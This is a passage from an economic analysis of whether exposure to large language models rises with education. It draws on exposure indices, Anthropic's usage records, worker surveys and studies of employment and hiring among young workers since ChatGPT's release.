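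Costs affect which exposed tasks firms automate. Sartor and colleagues cite a study of computer vision in which only a minority of the exposed tasks would be worth automating at current costs. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) point out that software has fixed costs too, such as building a simulated workplace to train a model, which is worthwhile only for tasks that people do on a large scale. They add that low pay weakens the case for automating some of the most suitable jobs. Both effects could tilt adoption towards educated workers even if technical exposure were the same for everyone.

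### What the ratings count

Raters using the beta rubric give a score of zero to tasks that need a lot of in-person contact. This is reasonable in a study of chatbots, which can't do physical work. But it means that a job's exposure rating for language models depends largely on how much physical work the job involves, and Sartor and colleagues note that physical tasks fall largely outside such measures "by construction". When they ranked 22 job families by exposure to robots and by exposure to language modelling, the two orders were almost exactly reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.93.

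The effect on the gradient can be large. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues correlated several exposure measures with occupations' median pay. The correlation was −0.56 for Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities and +0.42 for the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Part of the difference arose because machines became better at writing and analysis. The rest arose because physical jobs, which are often poorly paid, moved from the exposed end of the scale to the unexposed end when researchers rated exposure to language models instead of machines in general.

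Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink rated how feasible it would be to train an AI on each task by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes repeated attempts and earns rewards for good results. The 43.9% of tasks that need a body automatically scored zero. The researchers then compared occupations' scores with the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, first including all tasks and then excluding those that need a body. The difference between the two comparisons helps show how much the physical divide matters.

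| Rating by Eloundou and colleagues | Correlation, all tasks | Correlation, screened tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha (GPT-4) | 0.576 | 0.549 |
| Beta (GPT-4) | 0.912 | 0.379 |
| Zeta (GPT-4) | 0.888 | 0.005 |
| Beta (people) | 0.854 | −0.102 |

Two indices can correlate highly while agreeing on very little beyond which jobs are physical, so a correlation of 0.912 does not by itself show strong agreement about which jobs AI will affect. Suppose roofers and cleaners score 0 on both indices, bookkeepers score 0.6 on the first and 0.9 on the second, and editors score 0.9 on the first and 0.6 on the second. The correlation across the four jobs is 0.85, although the indices rank bookkeepers and editors in opposite orders.

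Alpha barely changes, probably because it gives no credit to many desk tasks and so already distinguishes between them. Zeta probably loses its correlation because it gives full credit to nearly every desk task, which leaves little variation to compare. The lower correlations don't show that the beta scores are wrong, because the two indices measure different things. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found that they disagree mostly about research, engineering and writing, where a model saves time but the result is hard to check or simulate.

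These figures measure agreement between indices, so they can't show directly whether exposure rises with education once physical work is left out. They do show that much of the indices' apparent agreement comes from their most consistent finding, that desk jobs are exposed and manual jobs are not.

### Education within desk work

Several measures allow a rough comparison of more and less educated people who all work at desks, and they don't agree on a direction.

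The abilities-based index for language modelling gives graduate jobs higher exposure scores, placing lawyers well above clerks. But clerks' lead over builders is nearly three times as large as lawyers' lead over clerks. The British index by Henseke and colleagues shows the same pattern, with professionals only slightly above the group that includes clerical staff, and skilled trades far below both.

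In the 2023 version of the International Labour Organization's index, the five most exposed occupations are all clerical: data entry keyers, typists, billing clerks, new accounts clerks and loan interviewers. Few of these jobs need a degree. Yet del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found a correlation of +0.28 between the index and pay across all occupations. An index can rank clerks above professionals and still have a positive gradient overall if it ranks most low-paid manual jobs below both.

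The reinforcement-learning index is similar. Its highest scores go to data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks. Average scores are 56.1 for computing and mathematics jobs, 53.2 for office and administrative support, 50.4 for business and finance, and 7.6 for construction. Exposure rises from 34.2 in the lowest tenth of the pay distribution to 42.7 in the eighth tenth, then falls to 39.0 in the highest. In a regression that also included seniority, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found no statistically significant link between an occupation's average salary and its score.

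Some adjustments shift exposure towards more educated workers. Weighting tasks by time shifted the highest exposure from clerical towards analytical occupations, and the newer ratings by Mouchel and colleagues shifted exposure towards law and finance. On balance, education seems to predict exposure only weakly within desk work, and whether the relationship is positive or negative depends on the measure. A study that scored individual workers on their non-physical tasks alone and then compared them by qualification would settle the question better than any of these comparisons between occupations.

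### Difficulty or medium

If difficulty alone determined which work language models reached first, exposure would be highest in the simplest jobs, and the education gradient would probably be negative, as it was for robots. There is some sign of this pattern within text tasks, where workers accepted models' answers less often in law and on longer tasks.

Graduates' jobs involve more text, so language models can attempt more of their tasks. This outweighs the lower acceptance rates and leaves graduates more exposed.

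But text may be too narrow a description of that medium. Power plant operators and air traffic controllers read and write little, and GPT-4's beta ratings are low for both. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink rate both jobs as highly suitable for reinforcement learning, because instruments record what happens and it is easy to check whether a decision worked. Exposure seems to depend on whether a task passes through a computer that can record it and act on it, as most desk work now does. A degree makes that kind of work more likely but doesn't itself create exposure, so a payroll clerk without one is more exposed to language models than a surgeon.

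## Records of how AI is used at work

Exposure ratings show which tasks a language model could speed up, but not whether people use one for those tasks. AI companies have evidence on this because requests to their models pass through their systems. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published such evidence since early 2025 in the Anthropic Economic Index. Software assigns each conversation to the closest task description in O*NET, so a request to fix a bug counts towards a programmer's task of correcting errors in software.

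Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, sampled a million conversations from Claude's chat service and a million requests that companies' software sent to Claude, all from one week in November 2025. Work accounted for 46% of the chat conversations and 74% of the requests from companies' software. Of the remaining chat conversations, 35% of the total were personal and 19% were coursework.

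In these records, as in the ratings, exposure is highest in desk work and rises with education. The records also show that people give AI much less work than the ratings suggest is possible. The size of the education gradient is less certain because Claude's customers are not representative of the workforce.

### How Anthropic builds observed exposure

In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic combined the usage records with the beta ratings to calculate observed exposure, a score they designed to help detect early effects on unemployment and hiring. They count a task as covered if a language model could in theory speed it up and the records contain enough work-related use of Claude for it. They give full weight to automation, in which AI does the task in a person's place, and half weight to augmentation, in which AI helps the person do it. Each task then counts in proportion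 to the working time it takes:

observed exposure = Σ (share of working time × weight for type of use)

Suppose an office administrator spends 50% of the week entering invoices, 30% writing letters and 20% greeting visitors. If people fully automate invoice entry, use Claude only as an assistant for letters and don't use it for greeting visitors, the job scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65.

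In computing and mathematical occupations, observed exposure is 33%, while the theoretical score is 94%. Some of this gap arises because observed exposure gives augmentation half weight. The 33% could mean that people automate tasks that take up a third of working time, or that they use Claude as an assistant on tasks that take up two thirds of it. Even in the second case, a lot of feasible work would have no recorded use. Raters also gave full credit to authorising prescription refills for pharmacies, but the researchers never saw anyone use Claude for it. Legal limits, specialised software and the need for human checking can all delay adoption.

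The raters were good at identifying tasks that people would not bring to a chatbot. Tasks they rated as infeasible account for only 3% of Claude use, and tasks they thought a model could speed up by itself account for 68%. The ratings are less helpful for predicting which feasible tasks people will give to a chatbot.

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers score 67%. Appel and colleagues found use of Claude for only two of the keyers' nine listed tasks, but one of them, reading documents and entering the data, takes up most of a keyer's time. Programmers usually have degrees, but customer service and data entry jobs rarely require one.

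At the other end, 30% of workers, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics, bartenders and lifeguards, have an observed exposure of zero. A zero means that use fell below the researchers' minimum, so some cooks may well use Claude for work.

### Who holds the exposed jobs

Massenkoff and McCrory matched the scores to American survey data from August to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. They compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to the 30% who scored zero. Among the most exposed workers, 17.4% had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed. The most exposed workers also earned 47% more on average and were 16 percentage points more likely to be women.

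This comparison leaves out the roughly 45% of workers in between. Most jobs in the zero group involve physical work, so the comparison mainly reflects the same divide between desk jobs and other jobs as the ratings. It gives little information about whether graduates in desk jobs are more exposed than clerks. More than four fifths of the most exposed workers had no graduate degree.

Newer records suggest that the mix of users is changing. Anthropic (2026) found in its June report that its most recent users bring lower-wage tasks than the technical early adopters did. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* describes use in February 2026 as spreading out but getting simpler. If this continues, the education gradient in recorded use could flatten even if the models' abilities stay the same.

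The June report also compared observed exposure with the answers of about 9,700 Claude users, who estimated how much of their work AI could do entirely by itself. Their estimates were generally higher than the observed scores for their occupations, possibly because these respondents use AI more than their colleagues do and because not everyone in an occupation does every task on its list. But people in occupations with higher observed exposure gave higher estimates, which is some evidence that the scores rank occupations sensibly.

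### The schooling that recorded tasks need

O*NET rates the education needed for occupations but not for individual tasks. Appel and colleagues therefore used official data on education by occupation to train a model that predicts, from a task's wording, how many years of schooling it needs. A task gets a high figure if it resembles the work of highly educated people, whoever does it. For example, the occupation of legal secretary is assigned 12 years of schooling, but its task of searching for relevant laws and court decisions gets 17.7 years because it resembles the work of lawyers.

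By this method, the average task in the American economy needs 13.2 years of schooling, and the average task in the Claude records needs 14.4. The 1.2-year gap fits the positive gradient in the ratings, but it isn't fully independent evidence. The schooling estimates come from occupations, so tasks that resemble desk work tend to get high estimates.

Appel and colleagues then removed the recorded tasks from each job and recalculated the average schooling required for the remaining tasks. The average fell for most occupations, so on this measure AI takes the more skilled part of the job. Travel agents' recorded tasks, for example, include planning and selling itineraries (13.5 years) and calculating the cost of a trip (13.4), while printing tickets (12.0) and collecting payment (11.5) remain. If these four tasks made up the whole job and took equal time, the average would fall from 12.6 years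 to 11.75.

Property managers show the opposite pattern, with Claude handling their sales records and rent comparisons while they keep the negotiations and board meetings. In Autor and Thompson's account, pay depends on how much expertise the remaining tasks require, so travel agents' wages would fall and their numbers could grow, while property managers would become fewer and better paid. However, years of schooling are only a rough measure of expertise. Connecting wires to a circuit breaker requires little formal schooling, but electricians would not give that task to someone untrained.

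The calculation also assumes that recorded use removes a task entirely. But someone who asks Claude to check a grant application still writes the application. Where most use is of this kind, the job may keep its most skilled tasks, and the worker may do them faster.

### If only automation counts

Users may benefit from AI as an assistant even if they would lose out when it does the task alone. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, 2025), published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, links an earlier release of the Claude records to American survey data on wages to test whether pay differs between these two kinds of use. It defines an occupation's exposure as its share of all Claude conversations, so a score of 20% means that the occupation accounts for a fifth of those conversations, not that AI can do a fifth of the job.

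More exposed occupations paid slightly more overall. When the researchers separated augmenting from automating use and controlled for job content and workers' characteristics, a 1% increase in augmenting use was associated with 2.5% higher wages, and a 1% increase in automating use with 2.3% lower wages. Pay averaged $37.62 an hour overall, $55 in the ten occupations where augmentation exceeded automation by the most, and $33 in the ten where automation exceeded augmentation by the most.

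The signs of these estimates are more believable than their size. Taken literally, the estimates mean that an occupation with 10% more augmenting use pays about a quarter more, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of the overall association as minor. Occupations with a lot of one kind of use usually have a lot of the other, so the two effects are hard to separate. The study also compares occupations at one point in time, so it can't show that augmentation raised anyone's pay. Well-paid people may simply have more work that suits a back-and-forth with a chatbot.

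Student use may also have distorted the result. The study attributes 20% of Claude use to university and college teachers, compared with 7.2% to software developers. But Appel and colleagues note that use in the education category is mostly help with coursework and review, along with preparing teaching materials. A student who asks Claude to explain a theorem may therefore raise the exposure of professors, a well-paid group, and Anthropic's classification treats requests for explanations as augmentation. Observed exposure avoids much of this problem because Massenkoff and McCrory count only work-related use.

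Appel and colleagues found that the share of Claude use that is automated is essentially unrelated to the education needed to write the request, both in the chat service and in companies' software. If that also held across occupations, counting only automated use would reduce every occupation's measured exposure by the same proportion. Suppose people use Claude for 40% of the work in graduate jobs and 10% in other jobs, and 45% of use is automated in both. Counting only automated use would lower these figures to 18% and 4.5%. Graduate jobs would still be four times as exposed, but the gap would fall from 30 percentage points to 13.5.

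The gap would narrow further if less educated workers' tasks were more often automated, as the wage results may suggest. If automation made up 30% of use in graduate jobs and 75% in other jobs, the automated shares would be 12% and 7.5%. The gap would close only if automation were four times as common in the less educated group's use as in the graduates' use. The gradient across the whole workforce would therefore probably stay positive, though the most exposed desk jobs could well be clerical ones.

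Two other findings suggest that clerical work is exposed to automation. About three quarters of the requests from companies' software are automated, and office and administrative tasks grew from 10% to 13% of those requests between August and November 2025. Anthropic found that users took about 1.5 times as many turns in work conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations as in those matched to the worst-paid third, so people seem to stay more involved in highly paid tasks.

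How much use counts as automation also depends on the product. A typical blog post takes 13 rounds of conversation in Anthropic's chat and office-assistant products, but a single request in Claude Code, its tool for longer independent work. In the chat service, the share of conversations in which users hand over a task with little further input rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. An education gradient based only on automation could therefore change when a company releases a new interface.

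### What workers report in surveys

Surveys cover a sample of all workers, including those who never use AI, so they provide a check on the company's records. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, used a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. Overall, 12% said they used AI tools such as ChatGPT at work. The share ranged from 1.5% in the fifth of occupations least exposed to language models to nearly 25% in the most exposed fifth.

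Workers were 10.1 percentage points more likely to use AI for each one-standard-deviation increase in their occupation's exposure. The difference fell to 6.6 points when Henseke controlled for education, seniority and computer use, and to 4.9 points with further controls for workplace and industry. About half of the link between exposure and use therefore reflects who holds the exposed jobs and where they work.

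Unlike occupation scores, the survey also shows how use varies with education among people in the same occupation. Graduates' lead in use over non-graduates in the same occupation was 2.7 points wider for each standard deviation of extra exposure, even after Henseke allowed for differences in their tasks and their influence at work. This means that graduates were using the technology sooner than their colleagues, though not that they were more exposed to it, if exposure means what a model could do. The education gradient was therefore probably steeper for use than for occupational exposure.

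Women are over-represented in the jobs with the highest observed exposure in Anthropic's worker profile, but in the European survey 9.7% of women used AI at work, compared with 13.8% of men. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, men were 7.5 percentage points more likely to use it than women in the same occupation. A woman's high exposure score may therefore come largely from conversations that men had with the chatbot.

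In the United States, use also varies widely by occupation. Henseke cites an American survey from 2024 in which nearly half of computing and mathematical workers used generative AI, compared with one in eight workers in personal services. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries in early 2026 and found that 43% of American workers and 32% of European ones used it for their jobs. (The 32% isn't directly comparable with Henseke's 12%, which comes from an earlier survey of many more countries, some of them much poorer.)

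Adoption differed by education in these countries too, but education isn't the main reason Americans use AI more than Europeans. Bick and colleagues attribute 55% of the gap to differences in the make-up of the workforce and its employers, with occupation, industry and firm size mattering more than demographics. When they also included whether employers encouraged workers to use AI, they could account for nearly all of the gap. These are statistical associations, but they suggest that how quickly less educated workers adopt AI will depend partly on whether their employers give them access to it.

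### One company's customers

The largest weakness of the usage records is that they cover only people who chose one product. Yin and Ogut (2026) compare Claude's users with the American workforce in *Who Uses AI?*. Computing and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of employment but 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of conversations through its business channel. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment but 0.7% of conversations.

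Adding more conversations doesn't solve this problem, because they come from the same unusual group of users. Yin and Ogut propose dividing an occupation's score by its over-representation on the platform. This ratio is about 9.4 for computing (32 / 3.4) and 0.08 for food preparation (0.7 / 8.8), so the adjustment sharply lowers computing's score and raises food preparation's.

Massenkoff and McCrory had reported that official American projections of job growth to 2034 were lower for occupations with higher observed exposure. The beta ratings alone did not show this pattern, so the finding seemed to favour usage data. The association shrank by 45% when Yin and Ogut reweighted the scores to match the workforce. In a separate test with employment data, an estimate based on Claude records shrank by 93%, while one based on Microsoft's Copilot, whose users more closely resemble the workforce,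 shrank by 42%.

The correction may go too far. Cooks use a chatbot less than programmers partly because there is less for it to do in a kitchen, and a measure of use should reflect that. Yin and Ogut also describe observed exposure as the beta rating weighted by each occupation's share of conversations, while Anthropic describes a minimum level of use above which a task counts as covered. Under Anthropic's rule, many more conversations about coding would barely raise a programming task's score once the task had passed the minimum, but cooks' tasks could still fall below it because few users are cooks. Even so, Yin and Ogut found that over-representation on AI platforms goes with higher wages and education, so the records probably exaggerate the education gradient somewhat.

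These records also leave out tasks that people do with another company's chatbot, and they can count tasks done with Claude towards the wrong job. Managers made up 23% of the users in Anthropic's June survey, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Managers seem to use Claude mostly for tasks such as writing and analysis, which the software counts towards the occupations whose task lists mention them.

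Firms that reorganise around AI make this matching harder. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. Some of the resulting tasks may not be in O*NET yet, and software that always picks the closest existing description would count them as part of an older job.

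## Employment, hiring and pay since 2022

Graduates in desk jobs are the most exposed to large language models, but so far they have not lost the most work since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Total employment in exposed occupations has hardly changed. The clearest decline is in the number of people under 30 in clerical and customer service jobs, many of which don't require a degree. Some graduates have also done badly, mostly in finding a first job and in what it pays, but economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

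### Total employment

Researchers who look for damage across whole occupations have found little. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks the mix of occupations in the American workforce because any major disruption should change it. Anthropic describes the changes in the Budget Lab's October 2025 report as unremarkable. Molly Kinder of Brookings, which worked on the research with Yale, told the magazine Money that even the most disruptive technologies have taken time to affect workers on a large scale. The occupational mix also misses some kinds of change. For example, it would stay the same if firms hired 40-year-old bookkeepers instead of 22-year-olds.

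Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic measured workers' "observed exposure" based on recorded use of Claude, then compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among those who scored zero. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment has risen slightly in the exposed group relative to the other, but the increase is too small to distinguish from chance. They estimate that their method could detect a difference of about one percentage point. Unemployment in the exposed group was around 3%, so they would notice if it doubled but could miss a rise to 3.7%.

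### Payroll records of young workers

The best-known evidence of harm comes from the records of ADP, which runs payroll for over 26 million workers at American firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used them to follow millions of workers month by month. It reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to the least exposed ones. The estimate compares groups of workers within the same firm, so a bad year at a firm with many young programmers can't explain it.

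Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated the study with data to June 2026 and led with a simpler comparison, sorting occupations into fifths by GPT-4's beta ratings of exposure. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grown about 10% in the other three.

shortfall = 1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19

Young workers' employment in exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in less exposed jobs. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment across all ages grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of jobs, compared with 6% overall. The 19% figure comes from the simpler of two methods, which showed a gap of 15% in July 2025, so the gap has grown by about four points in a year. The 16% figure is a within-firm estimate. It still shows a gap in the same direction, but it became less stable after the researchers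 improved how they match job titles to occupations.

Firms seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more. Young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, by at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. In occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks, young workers' employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation of extra automated use. Use that augments workers had no clear effect on young workers' employment and was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40.

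The ADP sample over-represents large firms and exposed occupations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. In the payroll records, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth. In the survey it fell only 2 points, which is within the margin of error. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, and disagree mostly about education, health and public administration. The payroll study probably describes white-collar industries well but overstates the effect on young workers in general.

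Its results also depend on whether the researchers adjust for education. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths to June 2026 is 18 points, but it falls to 9 when they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates. In a second sample of firms, the same adjustment reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, which is no longer distinguishable from zero. If an occupation's share of graduates mostly indicates how much of its work AI can do, the adjustment removes part of the real effect. But if the share reflects something else that hurt educated young people, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is better.

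Exposure predicted employment losses best in occupations where few workers have a degree. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have one, employment grew in the least exposed jobs and fell in the most exposed, and this difference extends to workers up to age 30. Employment also fell overall in occupations where more than 70% have a degree, but the change differed little by exposure.

### Young workers without degrees

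Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, reached a similar result using the Current Population Survey, a nationally representative survey of about 60,000 American households a month. They first built an exposure score that changes as the technology improves. They split O*NET tasks into 99,157 pieces, and three language models rated each piece at four stages: machine learning before ChatGPT, chatbots, reasoning models and AI agents. Each task gets three scores out of 100: the time AI could save (A), the share AI could finish alone (B), and the share in which a person keeps an advantage, for example because the work needs legal authority or physical presence (C).

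exposure = (A + B + (100 − C)) / 3

A task with an A of 60, a B of 30 and a C of 45 scores 48. The average occupation's score rose from about 12 at the first stage to 45 at the last. The researchers studied this increase rather than the final score because the increase better predicts which workers say they use AI.

They then compared the number of people in each occupation in the first half of 2023 with the number three years later, adjusting for the age, sex, race, education and region of its workforce. The table shows how much more or less employment changed for each standard deviation of extra increase in exposure. That is about 12 points, roughly the gap between the average office job and the average computing job. (The figures are in log points, which are close to percentages at this size.)

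| Group | Change in number of workers | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | −1.9 | −4.7 to +1.0 |
| Under 30, no degree | −9.8 | −14.9 to −4.7 |
| Under 30, degree | −2.9 | −9.7 to +3.9 |
| 30 to 49, no degree | −3.1 | −7.6 to +1.5 |
| 30 to 49, degree | +4.5 | +0.3 to +8.7 |

The largest fall is among young people without a degree, and the only clear gain is among graduates in mid-career. This pattern is nearly the opposite of the exposure gradient. Dominski and colleagues ran the same comparison for the years before ChatGPT and found almost no difference for young workers without a degree, so the decline does not simply continue an older trend.

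The estimate for young graduates is much less certain than the one for young non-graduates. It ranges from a loss of nearly 10 to a gain of nearly 4, so graduates may have lost about as much as non-graduates. The survey clearly shows that young people without degrees lost ground in exposed jobs, but it only suggests that they lost more than young graduates did.

Their losses are easier to understand given who works in exposed occupations. In the quarter of occupations where exposure rose most, 63% of workers have a bachelor's degree, compared with 11% in the quarter where it rose least. But 37% of workers in the first group do not have a degree, and many of them do office and administrative work. Such work employs 11% of all American workers, and its exposure rose about as much as that of legal, business and engineering jobs.

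The researchers also calculated how much each occupation contributed to the fall among workers under 30. Office and administrative jobs account for 42% of it, although they employ 13% of young workers, and customer service representatives account for about a quarter. Computing and mathematical jobs account for 2%, although their exposure rose the most. About two fifths of the estimate comes from jobs such as nursing and food service, where exposure rose less than average and employment of young workers held up. The result therefore depends partly on growth in less exposed jobs, which could have other causes, such as demand for health care.

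The number of young people without degrees in these occupations fell because fewer entered, according to Dominski and colleagues, who linked consecutive monthly interviews with the same people. For each standard deviation of exposure, about 1.5 fewer per 100 entered each month, mostly because fewer came from unemployment or from outside the labour force. The number leaving did not rise, and young people without degrees who had worked in these occupations did not become more likely to be unemployed. The linked sample is small, but the finding agrees with the payroll records and with an analysis of hiring by Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic. In that analysis, the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds started jobs in highly exposed occupations fell 14% from its 2022 level. The drop was barely statistically significant, and older workers showed no similar decline.

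A fall in hiring is hard to see in unemployment figures because the survey assigns unemployed people to their last occupation. A school leaver who never gets a first job in a call centre does not count as an unemployed call-centre worker. That person may have found other work or gone back to school, so a fall in hiring is less serious than a wave of dismissals, but the other work may be a worse job.

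The opposite happened among graduates. Their unemployment rate rose by 0.55 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in their occupation's exposure, even as the number of mid-career graduates in more exposed jobs grew. The researchers interpret this as higher turnover, with more graduates being hired and more losing their jobs. Graduates have therefore been affected too, but their losses look different from those of young people without degrees.

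The decline among young workers is also recent. It is 3 to 5% per standard deviation in comparisons that end in 2025, and reaches 8% only in those that end in the first half of 2026. Companies started to use AI agents widely at about that time, but two quarters are too few to separate the agents' effect from that of other changes.

### New graduates

Studies of new university graduates have reached conflicting results. In *Graduating into Disruption*, a US Census Bureau study, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) scored the exposure of college majors instead of occupations. They averaged the exposure of the jobs that each major's recent graduates had taken before language models spread, so later changes in the behaviour of employers and students can't affect the scores. The September 2026 version estimates that employment among the most exposed graduates initially fell by 5 percentage points and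 their earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

The best evidence that losses rise with exposure among educated people compares graduates only with one another, so it can't show whether they did worse than people without degrees. The most exposed majors probably include computer science, so some of their losses may be due to the technology industry cutting back at the same time.

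Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment among recent graduates as a whole. They used the Current Population Survey to study people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree in June, July and August 2026, the first summer in which they thought AI use at work might be common enough to matter. They compared the figures with earlier summers because unemployment among new graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year. Unemployment also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The result held when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed".

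The two results can both be right. If employment fell by 5 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of graduates and didn't change among the rest, it would fall by only 1 point among all graduates, which a survey could easily miss. A graduate who takes a job in a shop after failing to find one in marketing counts as employed, but the lower pay appears in the Census earnings data. Young people without degrees are also an awkward comparison group if AI is reducing their hiring too.

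Smith (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, concluded in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* that generative AI had reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people. Dodini and Smith, in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, analysed millions of online job advertisements and found that the technology was changing labour demand in Texas, where the share of surveyed firms using AI had risen from 40% to two thirds in two years. Advertisements are only an indirect measure of hiring, because employers can post jobs they have little intention of filling. Analysts at the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, agreed in *Class of 2026* that graduates work in more exposed occupations but did not think exposure was driving the weak job market.

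In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) combined millions of LinkedIn profiles with 3 million university syllabi to test whether studying subjects that AI is good at had become a mistake. They counted the tasks exposed to language models that each course of study covered. Among people who started their first job after ChatGPT's release, those with more exposed coursework found that job slightly sooner and earned slightly more.

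This doesn't necessarily contradict the Census result, because the comparisons differ. Frank and colleagues compared graduates in the same broad field and from the same university, while Orr and colleagues compared majors. Computer science graduates could be struggling as a group while those who learned more programming do a little better than their classmates. The benefit is tiny, though, and the earnings figures are a model's estimates, not recorded pay.

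### Europe

Evidence from Europe is more mixed. Dominski and colleagues cite several studies that found little overall effect on employment or earnings, including Humlum and Vestergaard's study of Danish workers. They also cite three 2026 papers that used Nordic administrative records and found little effect on young workers.

Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues did find losses in Europe. Their paper, *Across the Atlantic*, used online career profiles to compare more and less exposed jobs within the same large firms from January 2021 to October 2025. By the end of the period, employment of junior staff in the most exposed fifth of jobs had fallen about 5% in the United States and 4% in the European Union relative to the least exposed fifth. The relative fall for entry-level staff, the rank below junior, was about 3% in both.

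The study's method may favour finding an effect. The researchers tried three exposure scores on a sample of companies from the Dow Jones index and chose the one that best matched job losses, a score based on the tone of news coverage. With that score, the fall in junior employment in the sample ranged from 2% in the least exposed fifth to 12% in the most exposed. With the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, the fall was still larger in the most exposed fifth, but the range was narrower, from 5% to 9%. The study also classes staff by seniority, not education, so it can't show whether losses rise or fall with education.

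Large firms could be cutting junior staff while the wider Nordic labour markets absorb them. The Finnish study that Bagnoli and colleagues review also covers only the first two years after ChatGPT's release, and the gap in the American payroll records has kept widening since then.

### Interest rates, technology hiring and remote work

All of these studies compare occupations that differ in many ways besides exposure to AI, and much else changed in 2022. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply from March, technology companies ended a pandemic hiring boom later in the year, and many offices kept remote work.

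Frank and colleagues have the most direct evidence that the decline began too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. They used unemployment insurance records to estimate workers' monthly chance of claiming benefits, by occupation and state. This risk is usually 20% to 80% lower in exposed occupations. The gap began to narrow in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and the risk did not rise faster afterwards. Graduates from the classes of 2021 and 2022 were also entering the most exposed jobs at lower rates before November 2022. *Are the entry level jobs drying up for young adults* (Conversable Economist, 2025) reports that young college graduates left unemployment faster than high school graduates until around 2019, when the order reversed.

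The benefit records mostly miss people looking for a first job, who often can't claim, and Frank and colleagues' main findings cover 2022 to 2024, before the largest falls in the Current Population Survey. The rise in claims was largest in computing and mathematics, which contributed almost nothing to the decline Dominski and colleagues measured. There may have been two separate slumps, one in technology jobs that began in early 2022 and a later one in clerical and customer service jobs.

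Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found changes before ChatGPT. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen about 30. Roughly the first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic boom, and that reversal was complete by November 2022. The other 17 took relative employment below its earlier level, and it has continued to fall for more than three years, longer than a simple correction after a boom should last.

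Interest rates explain little of the decline in the payroll data. The occupations most sensitive to rates include construction, which has low exposure to AI, and adjusting for this sensitivity left the 18-point gap unchanged. The gap has also kept widening since rates peaked. The adjustment relies on how occupations responded to rates before 2020, mainly in goods-producing industries, so it could miss an effect on office work.

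The technology slump can't explain the losses outside technology either, because both American studies found nearly the same decline among young workers after excluding computing occupations. The slump is a better explanation for the troubles of computer science graduates.

Remote work is harder to rule out. Economists at the New York Fed argue that employers avoid hiring inexperienced people into remote teams because they are hard to train from a distance. FOX 4's *Blame this, not AI, for rising unemployment among young college graduates* reports that unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from 3.1% in 2017–2019 to 3.7% in 2022–2025. Dominski and colleagues report that the economists attribute about two thirds of the increase to remote work. Fairlie and Wu also found some link between unemployment in 2026 and occupations that can be done remotely.

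Dominski and colleagues tested how much of the decline among workers under 30 remained after accounting for remote work and other possible causes.

| Adjustment | Change in workers under 30 |
|---|---|
| None | −8.2 |
| Computing occupations removed | −8.5 |
| Industry | −6.6 |
| Change in remote work since 2023 | −7.6 |
| Level of remote work in 2023 | −5.7 |
| Both remote-work measures | −4.7 |

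Remote work could account for up to almost half of the decline, and the last estimate is only weakly significant. But remote work and AI exposure both depend on whether a job is done on a computer, so adjusting for one removes some of the other. Jobs that people can't do from home provide a cleaner test, because remote training is unlikely to explain changes in them. Bank tellers, receptionists and office clerks mostly work on site, and in the payroll records, young people's employment in such jobs also grew more slowly where exposure was higher.

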